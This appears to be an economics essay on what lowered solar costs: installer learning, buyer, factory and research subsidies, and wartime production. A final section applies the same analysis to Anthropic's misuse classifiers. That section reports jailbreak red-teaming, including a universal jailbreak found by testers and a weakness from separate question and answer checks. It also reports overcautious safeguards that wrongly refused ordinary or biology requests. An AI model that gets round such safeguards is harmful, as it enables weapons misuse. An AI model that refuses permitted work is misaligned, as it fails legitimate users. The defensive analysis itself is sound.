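Economists have measured learning-by-doing most directly in home installation, because California had many installers who bought similar hardware but had different amounts of experience. In module factories, experience, plant size and research all grew together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

However, installers publish their prices, not their costs. An installer who becomes more efficient may keep the savings as profit, in which case the price does not reflect the learning. A new firm may also charge less to win jobs and gain experience. Subtracting the cost of hardware from the price therefore gives a misleading measure of the installer's other costs.

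*A Policy by Any Other Name* (Bradt, 2024) dealt with this by modeling the market. The data cover 95 percent of the home systems installed in California between 2008 and 2013, grouped by installer, county and quarter. Bradt first estimated how customers respond to prices, and used that to work out how much profit each installer could make on a job. Subtracting the profit and the hardware cost from the price gives the installation cost. In the model, each firm's installation cost depends on its own past output and that of its rivals, and firms decide how much to sell, whether to enter the market and when to leave.

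Bradt estimates that a 1 percent increase in a firm's experience lowers its installation cost by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. If that held at every scale, the cost would fall by 38 to 46 percent with each doubling of experience, a far higher learning rate than the 26 percent ITRPV calculates for modules. Over the six years, learning reduced installation costs by an average of $1.12 a watt. The average cost of a complete system fell from $8.63 to $3.55 a watt, so learning by installers accounts for 22 percent of the fall, which Bradt rounds to a quarter.

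In *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations* (2013), Bollinger and Gillingham used data on all solar installations in California from 2002 to 2012. They too built a model that allows for changing profits and for firms that price low to gain experience. In their 2023 revision, they attribute a decline of only about 12 cents a watt to learning, roughly a ninth of Bradt's figure.

The studies cover different periods and types of customer, but those differences probably aren't large enough to explain a gap that wide. Bradt points out that Bollinger and Gillingham treat the set of firms in the market as given and don't allow for lasting differences in productivity. A firm that is efficient for reasons other than learning tends to have low costs and grow quickly, which looks like learning. Correcting for this would normally lower the estimate of learning, but Bradt's estimate is higher.

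### How much rivals learn from one another

The two studies also disagree about spillovers. Bradt finds that a firm learns 82 percent as much from a rival's installation as from its own. The size of the spillover depends on where the rivals gained their experience, which suggests that the knowledge spreads partly through the local market. Workers may change employers, firms can see one another's work, and permit officials may get quicker with practice, which helps every installer in the area.

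Bollinger and Gillingham find only small spillovers. Slides from a 2014 talk give more detail, but with larger estimates of learning than the later paper. Bollinger and Gillingham then estimated that 1,000 installations by a firm in a county cut its costs there by 32 percent, while 1,000 of its own installations elsewhere cut them by 16 percent. The same number of installations by competitors cut them by 0.63 percent, about a fiftieth as much as the firm's own local work. By these estimates, a firm's experience in other counties cut its costs half as much as local experience did, which fits Klemun and colleagues' finding that soft improvements do not transfer easily between places.

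High spillovers may help explain why Bradt's estimate of learning is so large. If a rival's experience lowers a firm's costs nearly as much as its own experience does, costs depend on the experience of the whole market, which in California rose quarter after quarter. Anything else that improved steadily could then look like learning, which is the problem Nordhaus described for experience curves. More powerful modules are an obvious candidate, since they reduce the labor needed per watt. Bradt's $1.12 is therefore better read as an upper estimate, and the firmest evidence for learning is the effect of a firm's installations on its own costs. The question is still open, and Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Equity in Transition*, reports new evidence of spillovers from data on individual American home systems.

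The size of the spillovers matters for policy because a firm has less reason to pay for experience that its competitors will share. But spillovers also make it cheaper for new firms to enter. In Bradt's simulations, a California rebate program with a budget of $2.2 billion raised the number of home systems by 4 percent and the number of installers by 9 percent. The program's effect was smaller when Bradt assumed weaker spillovers.

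Some savings on installation don't depend on installers' experience. In the same slides, Bollinger and Gillingham describe Solarize, a program in which volunteers promoted solar power in their own towns, one approved installer did the work, and neighbors got a group price. In participating Massachusetts towns, prices fell by between 45 cents and $1.30 a watt during the campaign. Part of the drop may have come from lower profits rather than lower costs, but it is several times the 12 cents that Bollinger and Gillingham attribute to learning.

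### Where repetition helps

Learning-by-doing seems to matter most in work that people do by hand, many times, under similar conditions, such as the work of roofing crews, permit clerks, and the operators who tuned the early wire saws. They mostly learn to do an existing task faster or with fewer mistakes, so the saving can't exceed the cost of the task. By 2012, hardware made up 54 percent of a California installer's price, and practice on the roof would not have made the panels cheaper.

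Research and borrowed tools change the task. A factory could have run its internal diameter saws for another 20 years and broken fewer blades, but that experience would not have produced wire saws. Practice alone would not have produced silver paste, which needed chemists, or high-efficiency cells either. Anyone who buys the product also gets these improvements, while an installer's skill mainly helps people who work nearby.

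Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. They suggest that each generation of turbines was larger and harder to install than the last, which offset whatever the crews had learned. Solar panels, by contrast, stayed about the same size while their output rose, so installers could keep repeating nearly the same job and got more watts each time.

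## What subsidies for buyers, factories and research achieved

The MIT team credits market-stimulating policies with about 60 percent of the fall in module costs. This estimate assumes that without those policies, nobody would have built bigger plants, gained experience or paid for private research. A decomposition can't test that assumption, because it only divides up the savings that occurred. Some of those savings might have come, perhaps more slowly, even if Germany had never guaranteed a price for solar electricity.

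Economists have tried two ways of estimating what would have happened without subsidies. One is to model how buyers and manufacturers make decisions, fit the model to the real market and run it again without the subsidies. The other is to compare places that introduced a subsidy with similar places that did not. For solar, subsidies for buyers seem to have had a large effect in a model of the world market but almost none in a comparison of Chinese cities.

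### Fifteen manufacturers in four markets

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) models the years 2010 to 2015, when the price of solar panels fell by 75 percent. It covers 15 manufacturers, which made about 70 percent of the world's conventional silicon panels, and four markets: Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world.

Gerarden used quarterly sales to estimate how much solar panel sales increase when the price falls or the subsidy rises. A 1 percent price cut raised sales by about 2.5 percent in Germany and by 1.3 to 1.5 percent elsewhere. Most of the subsidies were guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Their effect is easy to see in Japan, where few people bought panels until the government introduced a guaranteed price after the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

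Gerarden inferred each firm's production costs from its market shares. Each firm in the model chooses how many watts to sell in each market, knowing that selling more lowers the price of everything it sells there. A firm with a large share loses more from a lower price, so it would sell that much only if its costs were low. This gives

production cost = price × (1 − market share / price elasticity)

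In the United States, where the elasticity is about 1.5, costs are about 97 percent of the price for a firm with 5 percent of the market and about 87 percent for a firm with 19 percent.

By this measure, firms with more efficient panels had lower costs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gerarden found that a 1 percent gain in conversion efficiency went with a 0.17 percent lower cost when comparing firms selling in the same quarter. The reduction was 1.81 percent when comparing each firm with itself over time and adjusting for the price of polysilicon. Depending on the estimate, efficiency explains between 3 and 32 percent of the fall in production costs over the period.

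In the last part of the model, a firm decides each quarter whether to pay a fixed sum for a more efficient panel, which lowers its costs from then on. Firms in the data upgraded slightly less than once a year. Gerarden calculated that an upgrade must have cost about $109 million for that pace to make business sense, with a margin of error from $56 million to $202 million. This is plausible, since the typical firm that published its accounts spent about $20 million a year on research and $200 million on plant and equipment.

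An upgrade costs a firm the same however many panels it sells, so more upgrades are profitable in a larger market. In the model, a subsidy for buyers leads to better technology by enlarging the market.

### Sales without the subsidies

Gerarden then modeled the market without subsidies. If production costs had still fallen as they did, people would have bought 51 percent fewer watts of panels from 2010 to 2015. German and Japanese subsidies each account for 24 percent of that difference, American subsidies for 18 percent, and subsidies in the rest of the world for 34 percent.

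But with fewer sales, firms would also have invested less. Allowing for this, Gerarden estimated that without subsidies for buyers, sales would have been 78 percent lower and would hardly have grown over the six years, and the price would have fallen only about a third as much. By that estimate, the subsidies caused about two thirds of the fall in price.

In Gerarden's model, only conversion efficiency responds to the size of the market. The 78 percent figure therefore depends on a large assumption, that subsidies reduced all other costs in the same proportion, and Gerarden calls the outcome "somewhat speculative". The table shows how much this assumption changes the value of the subsidies to buyers, manufacturers and the climate. Values are for 2010 to 2029, in 2010 dollars, before subtracting government spending.

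| What responds to the subsidies | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Sales only | $40 billion |
| Sales and conversion efficiency | $41 billion |
| Sales and all production costs | $96 billion |

The middle row is probably too low. It relies on the 0.17 percent estimate, although a 1 percent gain in efficiency should by itself lower the cost per watt by about 1 percent. The low figure could be right only if better panels cost much more per square meter to make, or if the efficiency of a firm's most efficient product, which Gerarden used as the measure, is a poor guide to the firm's average. The model also leaves out economies of scale, because a firm's unit cost in it doesn't depend on how much the firm produces. In the MIT cost equation, larger plants account for over a third of the fall in cost after 2001.

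The estimate in the bottom row is probably too high. Part of the fall in cost came from the end of the polysilicon shortage, which weaker demand would have eased sooner. Chinese local governments also subsidized factories and would presumably have continued to some extent. Without subsidies for buyers, sales would therefore most likely have dropped by between 51 and 78 percent. Even at the lower figure, those subsidies accounted for half of the market.

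### Who benefited from Germany's subsidies

Gerarden also ran the model with only the German subsidies removed. To isolate their effect on technology, Gerarden kept demand in every country the same and changed only the manufacturers' costs. Over the six years, buyers outside Germany bought 86 percent of the extra panels sold because German subsidies had spurred innovation.

The 86 percent figure is the share of additional sales from cheaper production that occurred abroad, not the share of panels German taxpayers paid for that ended up there. Cheaper production adds sales wherever people buy panels, and Germany made up about 13 percent of sales in Gerarden's data, so an 86 percent share for other countries is roughly what one would expect. Most of the extra sales were in Germany at first and shifted abroad as other markets grew.

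A government that considers only its own citizens will tend to spend too little on such subsidies, because most of the benefit from better technology goes to other countries. Gerarden therefore argues that governments should coordinate their support.

### Chinese cities with and without subsidies

Gerarden's model covers subsidies for buyers. China's local governments also subsidized factories and research, and they did so at different times, which makes a comparison possible. For *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 78 solar subsidy policies that city governments had introduced by 2020. Of 358 cities, 43 had at least one. For example, Beijing paid buyers 1 yuan per watt in 2010, Hefei offered 12 percent of the cost of a new production line in 2018, and Guilin gave 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) to any firm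 whose research center earned provincial certification. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also collected records of patents, revenue, production capacity and exports for 1,718 panel makers.

They used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. Suppose that solar firms in a city filed 10 patents a year before it introduced a subsidy and 25 a year afterwards. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the whole industry was growing. An ordinary difference-in-differences study would subtract the average rise in cities without subsidies. If that was 3, the study would attribute the other 12 patents a year to the subsidy. But cities where solar was already growing quickly may be more likely to subsidize it, and their patents would have risen faster than average even without a subsidy.

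The synthetic version replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It chooses the weights so that, before the subsidy, patents in the comparison group rose and fell in step with those in the subsidizing city. If patents in this weighted group went from 6 to 13, the estimated effect of the subsidy is 15 minus 7, or 8. The group can start from a lower level, as it does here, because the method compares only changes. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues made a separate estimate for each group of cities that started subsidies in the same year, then averaged the results.

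They found that subsidies raised patenting by 64 percent, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in an average city, and that the effect lasted at least 13 years. The table shows the effect of each type of subsidy as a multiple of the outcome expected from the comparison group, so a value of 2 means that the subsidy doubled the outcome.

| Outcome | Any subsidy | For buyers | For factories | For factories and research |
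|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Number of solar firms | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Revenue | 2.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Panel capacity (to 2013) | 8.1 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 18.7 |

The largest multiples are rough because many cities started with almost no solar industry, so a single new factory could multiply their capacity many times over. The ranking is clearer, since factory subsidies had large effects on every outcome, while none of the effects of buyer subsidies can be distinguished from zero. But the margin of error for buyer subsidies is wide. For patents, it runs from a fall of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

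More patents don't necessarily mean better technology, and other researchers have found that Chinese subsidies produced many worthless ones. But Banares-Sanchez and colleagues got similar results when they weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. They also trained a program on 3,299 hand-labeled patents to recognize those that describe improvements to manufacturing, such as fewer production errors. Factory subsidies increased the number of these patents too, which they take as evidence of learning-by-doing. This evidence is suggestive, but the improvements could equally have come from firms' research departments.

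Research subsidies are harder to judge because every city that offered them also subsidized factories. Patenting rose more in cities that had both than in cities with factory subsidies as a whole, but the difference is well within the margin of error. So the comparison of cities shows that factory subsidies worked, but gives little evidence of what research subsidies added.

### From single cities to the whole industry

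Cities bordering a subsidizing city also gained, which suggests that subsidies did more than move firms between neighboring cities without enlarging the industry. In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that patents in these bordering cities rose by about 45 percent and revenue by about 85 percent, relative to a comparison group. The neighbors apparently gained more from shared knowledge and suppliers than they lost in business. If some of them were also in the comparison group for the main results, the estimates in the table above are too low.

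To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of all the cities. In the model, grid operators in each city generate electricity from solar and coal, and buy equipment from firms across the country. The firms decide whether to enter the market, how much to make and whether to pay a fixed cost to innovate. Innovating lowers a firm's own costs and, a year later, those of other solar firms. The researchers then chose subsidy rates that made the simulated cities respond as the real ones had: 16 percent of production costs for factories, 8 percent of the cost of solar power for buyers, and 12 percent of the fixed cost of innovating.

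With these subsidies, the model's solar industry grows greatly between 2006 and 2020, and the price of its products halves. Without them, innovation and revenue still rise by about 270 percent and the price falls by a quarter. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the subsidies explain 45 percent of the growth in innovation, 38 percent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in price. The first two shares look slightly low because they divide the effect of the subsidies by the industry's final size. Dividing by its growth gives 53 and 46 percent.

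The estimated share of the price decline due to subsidies has a more serious problem, because the model reproduces only part of that decline. In the model, the price halves, but the real price of solar panels fell by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019. The subsidies explain half of the model's decline. Without them, its price would fall to 75 percent of the 2006 level instead of 50 percent. That difference lowers the price by a third, which on a logarithmic scale is about a sixth of a 91 percent fall. The subsidies may have caused some of the rest too, but the simulation provides no evidence that they did. In an article for general readers, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues write that the policies explain about half of the global price decline since 2004, which is a stronger claim than their model supports.

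### Why research subsidies look cheapest

The model can also simulate other ways of spending the same money. In the research-heavy version, every city pays about 75 percent of the fixed cost of innovating, which is enough to persuade every solar firm to innovate, and spends the rest on subsidies for buyers and factories. The table compares four ways of using the budget. "Gain to consumers" is the increase in what Chinese households get from their spending on energy.

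| Use of the budget | Gain to consumers | Extra revenue per $1 of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mix | 12% | $1.65 |
| Buyers only | 11.3% | $1.04 |
| Factories only | 9.2% | $1.69 |
| Mostly research | 52% | $5.24 |

Research subsidies come out far ahead in the model. A factory subsidy pays part of the cost of every panel, so the bill grows with output, while a research subsidy pays part of a one-time cost. Subsidized factories also take some of their business from factories in other cities. Most importantly, a firm's innovations also benefit its competitors, so firms innovate too little without a subsidy. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues regard this as the main problem that solar subsidies solved. When they halved the strength of this spillover to competitors, the gain from the research-heavy plan dropped from 52 to 27 percent, while the gain from the actual mix of subsidies barely changed.

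The ranking held in every variation they reported, but there are good reasons to doubt the size of the advantage. Only ten cities subsidized research, and they paid an estimated 12 percent of its cost. The simulation extends this to 75 percent in 358 cities, far outside the data. The model also treats innovation as a yes-or-no choice that always succeeds and raises productivity by about 6 percent. Real research often fails, and paying for more of it usually means paying for less promising projects. Finally, the researchers estimated the spillover by relating firms' output to earlier patents by other firms in the same province, but firms in a booming province would tend to do well together even if they learned nothing from each other.

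Banares-Sanchez and colleagues count the additional revenue in the revenue column as a benefit because the firms spend most of it in China, on wages, machinery and materials. But those workers and materials could have produced something else, so the true gain is smaller than $1.65 for each dollar spent. When the researchers add the value of lower carbon emissions, the figure for the actual mix rises to $3.24. Counting revenue also favors factory subsidies over buyer subsidies, because exported panels earn money for Chinese firms while panels on Chinese roofs mainly help Chinese consumers. The calculation leaves out the benefit of cheaper panels to people in other countries.

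### Panels bought in one city and made in another

Gerarden's study found that subsidies for buyers doubled the world market, while Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that they did almost nothing for local solar industries in Chinese cities. The main reason for the difference is that buyers can order panels from other cities. When Beijing pays its residents to install panels, the extra sales go to manufacturers all over China, including those in the comparison cities. Comparing Beijing's solar industry with that of other cities will therefore show little effect, however much the subsidy helped the industry as a whole. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues give this explanation and list a better understanding of buyer subsidies as a next step. Buyer subsidies did reduce local air pollution, which factory subsidies did not, so people evidently were installing the panels.

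The same limitation applies to foreign subsidies. A comparison between Chinese cities can't show the effect of anything that affects them all alike, such as Germany's guaranteed prices. The national model treats demand from the rest of the world as background growth, which remains when the researchers remove the city subsidies. Much of that demand existed only because foreign governments were paying for it. Conversely, Gerarden removes subsidies for buyers everywhere, including China, but keeps the wider industry that Chinese factory subsidies had helped to build.

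The estimates measure different things, so they can't be added up. Buyer subsidies are estimated to account for two thirds of the fall in price and Chinese city subsidies for half, which comes to more than 100 percent because their effects overlap. Chinese cities could attract large factories because people abroad were buying panels, and foreign subsidies paid for so many panels partly because those factories made them cheaply. Removing either kind of subsidy would have undone some of the same progress.

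National governments therefore have to weigh the three kinds of subsidy on mixed evidence. The evidence for buyer subsidies comes from a model of the world market. The evidence for factory subsidies comes from a direct comparison and is the strongest of the three, but it shows more about where factories locate than about world prices. The claim that research subsidies are the best value comes from a simulation, although the MIT team's finding that research caused most of the fall in cost also supports it.

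### What wartime orders show about volume

Buyer and factory subsidies both increase production. It is hard to tell from solar data whether production itself lowers costs, because falling prices also raise sales, as Nordhaus showed. The ideal test would be an industry whose customers ordered huge quantities for reasons unrelated to price and then stopped.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found something close to this in American military production during the Second World War. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, price was among the government's criteria for awarding contracts. By March 1942, the only criteria were speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Orders rose and fell with battlefield needs.

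The data are useful because production rose and then fell, which separates the effect of cumulative production from that of the passage of time. Ford's M-20 armored car went into production in May 1943, and output reached 400 a month by September but had dropped steeply by the following spring. The labor needed for each car continued to fall even when Ford was making fewer of them. That fits the idea that the total number made matters, and is hard to explain by economies of scale, which should have reversed as output fell.

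Lafond and colleagues gathered monthly labor records for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles, early and late costs for 523 military products, and price indexes for the branches of the War Department. They estimated that cumulative production and a steady trend that would have continued regardless of how much the factories made contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

An equal split would reduce solar's learning rate between 2001 and 2021 from 28 percent to about 15 percent. Subsidies that increase sales would then lower panel prices only about half as fast as the simple curve implies.

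The split may be different for solar. Lafond and colleagues found that costs responded strongly to experience for some products and weakly for others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Building ships and aircraft also took much manual labor, the kind of work in which practice helps most, whereas solar factories became highly automated. Government contractors had only a weak incentive to save money, because the government renegotiated contracts afterwards and allowed a "fair profit" on whatever the work had cost. This may have slowed learning compared with a competitive market.

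Lafond and colleagues' finding supports the claim that large orders lower costs, but it doesn't show whether they do so by giving workers practice or by giving firms a reason to pay for engineers and laboratories, as in Gerarden's model. The researchers use cumulative production to stand for everything that grew along with it, including research on the product, and they don't try to separate the two.

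### Innovation outside China

Subsidies for buyers enlarge the market for manufacturers everywhere, while subsidies for factories in one country give its firms an advantage, and their rivals may respond by cutting research. The American think tank ITIF (2020) reported that patenting and the ratio of research spending to sales both dropped sharply in the solar industry after Chinese production took off. The falling ratio is weak evidence of a cut in research, because sales can grow faster than research spending, but that wouldn't explain the fall in patents.

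*The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) tested whether Chinese competition was responsible. For each firm outside China with solar patents, it measured how far the firm's main markets overlapped with the countries that mattered most to Chinese firms. Sales figures by country were not available, so it identified a firm's markets by where the firm had filed patents up to 2009. Filing abroad is expensive, and firms tend to do it only where they expect to sell. A firm that patented mainly in the United States, Japan or Germany was more exposed to Chinese competition than one that patented mainly in Austria.

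The more exposed firms later filed fewer solar patents than the less exposed ones. The gap became consistent from 2013 and grew over time, which fits the gradual spread of Chinese subsidies and the delay between research and patents. When Gentile and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's policies, the gap remained but became clear only from about 2015. They describe the study as preliminary and ask readers not to cite its numbers. They think China was unlikely to be the only cause, since patenting outside China began to decline before the effect of competition became consistent. Cheap American shale gas, which made other sources of energy less attractive, probably contributed.

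Whether the world lost out depends on how good Chinese research became. In a model of China and the United States, Gentile and colleagues find that Chinese subsidies speed up the adoption of solar power at first but can slow it in the long run, because they shift research away from the country where it was more productive. That result assumes that American researchers keep the advantage they had before the subsidies, an assumption that Gentile and colleagues doubt and are revising. According to Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, Chinese laboratories now set almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, up from none before 2005.

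## The cost of a misuse classifier broken down in the same way

No AI safety technique has a cost record as long as the one for solar panels. The closest is in two papers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The first, published in January 2025, reported the compute overhead of a misuse classifier, meaning the extra computation as a percentage of the cost of serving the model. The second, published in January 2026, reported the overhead of the classifier's successor and of two versions in between. Overhead fell from 23.7 percent for the first classifier to roughly 1 percent for its successor, a drop of about 96 percent. Solar modules took from 1980 to 2012 to get cheaper by the same proportion.

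### What the classifiers do

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. They consider these the main danger because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many separate steps to make such a weapon.

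Their defense adds two smaller AI models, called classifiers, to the main one. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed (explaining high-school chemistry) and what is not (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model then produces example questions and answers for each rule, and the researchers train the classifiers on these examples. If the rules change, they can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

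Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, a more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent while refusing an extra 0.38 percent of conversations. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system, and one entry was a universal jailbreak.

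In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in stages and measured each stage. In the table, a serious weakness means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
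|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small model screens first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe screens first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### Reading the before and after figures

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the old system's refusal rate of 0.38 percent with 0.05 percent for the new one, a drop of 87 percent. But the 0.38 percent was an increase of about 19 refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old system on production traffic, it refused only 0.073 percent. Compared with that rate, the new system refused about a third less, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the new system.

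The gain in security is also less certain than the table suggests, because serious weaknesses are so rare. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one in 198,000 on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. But testers of the later versions could see sample questions and earn larger rewards, which should have made weaknesses easier to find, so the improvement is probably real.

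The two overhead percentages have different denominators. The 23.7 percent is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, while the 1 percent applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a larger one. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. The relative costs in the table are a better basis for explaining the fall because they compare the classifiers with one another.

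### A cost equation for one request

The cost of protecting one request has three parts:

cost per request = (added computation × price of computation) + (wrong refusal rate × loss per wrong refusal) + (development cost / number of requests)

The first term can be worked out for the 2025 system. Sharma and colleagues found that an average request had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They priced these at Anthropic's public rates. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the main model costs 6.7 cents per request. The classifiers read all 19,930 tokens at 80 cents per million, which comes to 1.6 cents, or 23.8 percent of the main model's cost. That is within a tenth of a percentage point of the published overhead.

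Input makes up 97 percent of what the classifiers read, so most of the 1.6 cents paid for reading a conversation that the main model had already read.

Nobody has published figures for the other two terms, so the next table uses invented ones. It assumes that a wrong refusal costs the company $2 in lost business and that each system costs $10 million to develop, spread over 10 billion requests. It uses the same 6.7-cent request and the published refusal rates for both systems.

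| Cents per request (illustrative) | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Wrong refusals | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Development | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.45 | 0.27 |

On these assumptions, computation falls from about two thirds of the total cost to a quarter, and further savings on it would make little difference. Refusals can easily cost more than everything else. At $2 per refusal, the prototype's 44 percent refusal rate would have cost 88 cents per request, thirteen times the cost of answering one.

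### What lowered the computation

The relative cost fell from 100 to 3.5, but it went up first. Judging the question and answer together strengthened the defense but raised the cost by 50 percent, because a larger classifier now had to read the answer as well. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, and they attribute a factor of 3 of that to the updated classifier alone. Replacing the small screening model with a probe cut the cost by another factor of 8. These savings multiply, so the next table shows their shares on a logarithmic scale, as in the MIT breakdown of module costs.

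| Change | Relative cost afterwards | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads question and answer | 150 | −12% |
| Newer classifier and faster software | 50 | 33% |
| A small model screens first | 27.8 | 18% |
| A probe replaces the small model | 3.5 | 62% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding, and the 50 is simply 150 divided by 3.

Screening works because almost all traffic is harmless. A cheap check reads everything and passes anything suspicious to the expensive classifier. The cost formula comes from an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*:

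total cost = cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check

The small model cost about a third as much as the main classifier and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Together they cost about 43 percent as much as using the main classifier for everything, and the small model accounted for 77 percent of that. The small model doesn't need to be very accurate, because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't turn a user away.

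A probe can do the first check with almost no extra computation because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. As the main model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total means that the text is probably harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

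Nearly 90 percent of the eightfold saving came from no longer running a second model on every request. In the published figures, the two-stage system cost 27.8 points, 21.4 for the small model and 6.4 for the main classifier. The probe removed almost all of the 21.4. It also sent only 5.5 percent of traffic to the main classifier instead of 10 percent, which cut the 6.4 to 3.5.

The same figures put the newer classifier's cost at 64 rather than 50 if it read all traffic. Either the factor of 3 is a generous rounding or suspicious exchanges are longer than average. With a cost of 64, the newer classifier would account for 25 percent of the fall instead of 33, and first-stage screening with a small model for 25 percent instead of 18. The probe's share is the same in both cases.

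In laboratory tests on stored exchanges, a probe followed by the classifier was a hundred times cheaper than the classifier alone. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges on to the classifier, so the saving can't have been more than about eighteenfold.

### Research, cheaper computing and fixed costs

Together, the three design changes account for about two thirds of the fall in cost. All of that counts as research under the MIT team's rule, which includes anything that needs a laboratory. Some of the ideas were old. Probes date back at least to 2016, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of the same approach at Google, traces cascades to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most candidates. As with the solar industry's wire saws, the work was in adapting a borrowed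 technique. For example, Cunningham and colleagues had to average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

Cheaper chips or electricity explain none of the fall in overhead, because they lower the cost of the main model and the classifier by the same proportion, although the dollar cost per request drops. The remaining third of the fall came from building the classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Haiku 3.5 and from improving the software that runs it. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate the two effects. Anthropic already wanted better small models and faster software for its ordinary products, so this part of the fall was probably a spillover, much as solar firms got cheaper silicon from the chip industry's suppliers.

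Spreading fixed costs over more requests doesn't affect the published overhead percentages either, because they leave out development. It could still greatly reduce the full cost per request. Anthropic has disclosed only small amounts: $95,000 in payments to testers of the prototype and $55,000 in prizes for the public demonstration. Salaries and training surely cost much more. If development cost $10 million, the invented figure from the illustration, a company serving 10 billion requests would pay a tenth of a cent for each. A small developer serving 10 million would pay a dollar for each, about fifteen times the cost of answering the request, so development would be nearly the whole cost of its safeguard.

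### Lessons from testers and users

Attacks by testers led to the only change that raised the cost. Further testing of the 2025 system showed that some attacks succeeded because the classifiers checked questions and answers separately. Checking them together cut the rate of serious weaknesses by more than half. Experience in solar factories mostly lowered the cost per watt, while here it improved protection but raised the cost, which the researchers then looked for ways to reduce.

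In the first bounty program, testers also found an apparent universal jailbreak that turned out to be a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which the researchers could then correct. The researchers used exchanges from later testing to set the threshold for the small screening model and to compare probes with classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two governments' AI testing bodies evaluated several versions of the classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. None of the papers puts a dollar value on these lessons. Paid attacks on an unreleased system are also closer to research than to learning-by-doing, so this category is as hard to pin down as it was for solar yields.

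Learning from ordinary use is easiest to see in refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and expected to reduce false alarms after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards at first blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model, Opus 5. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards, sometimes in the middle of a task. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the update cut these handovers by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

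Handing a question to a weaker model also reduces the harm from each false alarm, because the user still gets an answer. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said that it lets some users work without the classifiers' restrictions, which is another way to limit that harm.

These savings matter most to scientists, because some users are refused far more often than the average. In the 2025 paper, the classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26 percent of those from a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests the problem will shrink as the underlying models improve, though each check will take more computation.

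### Attackers adapt and the protected model changes

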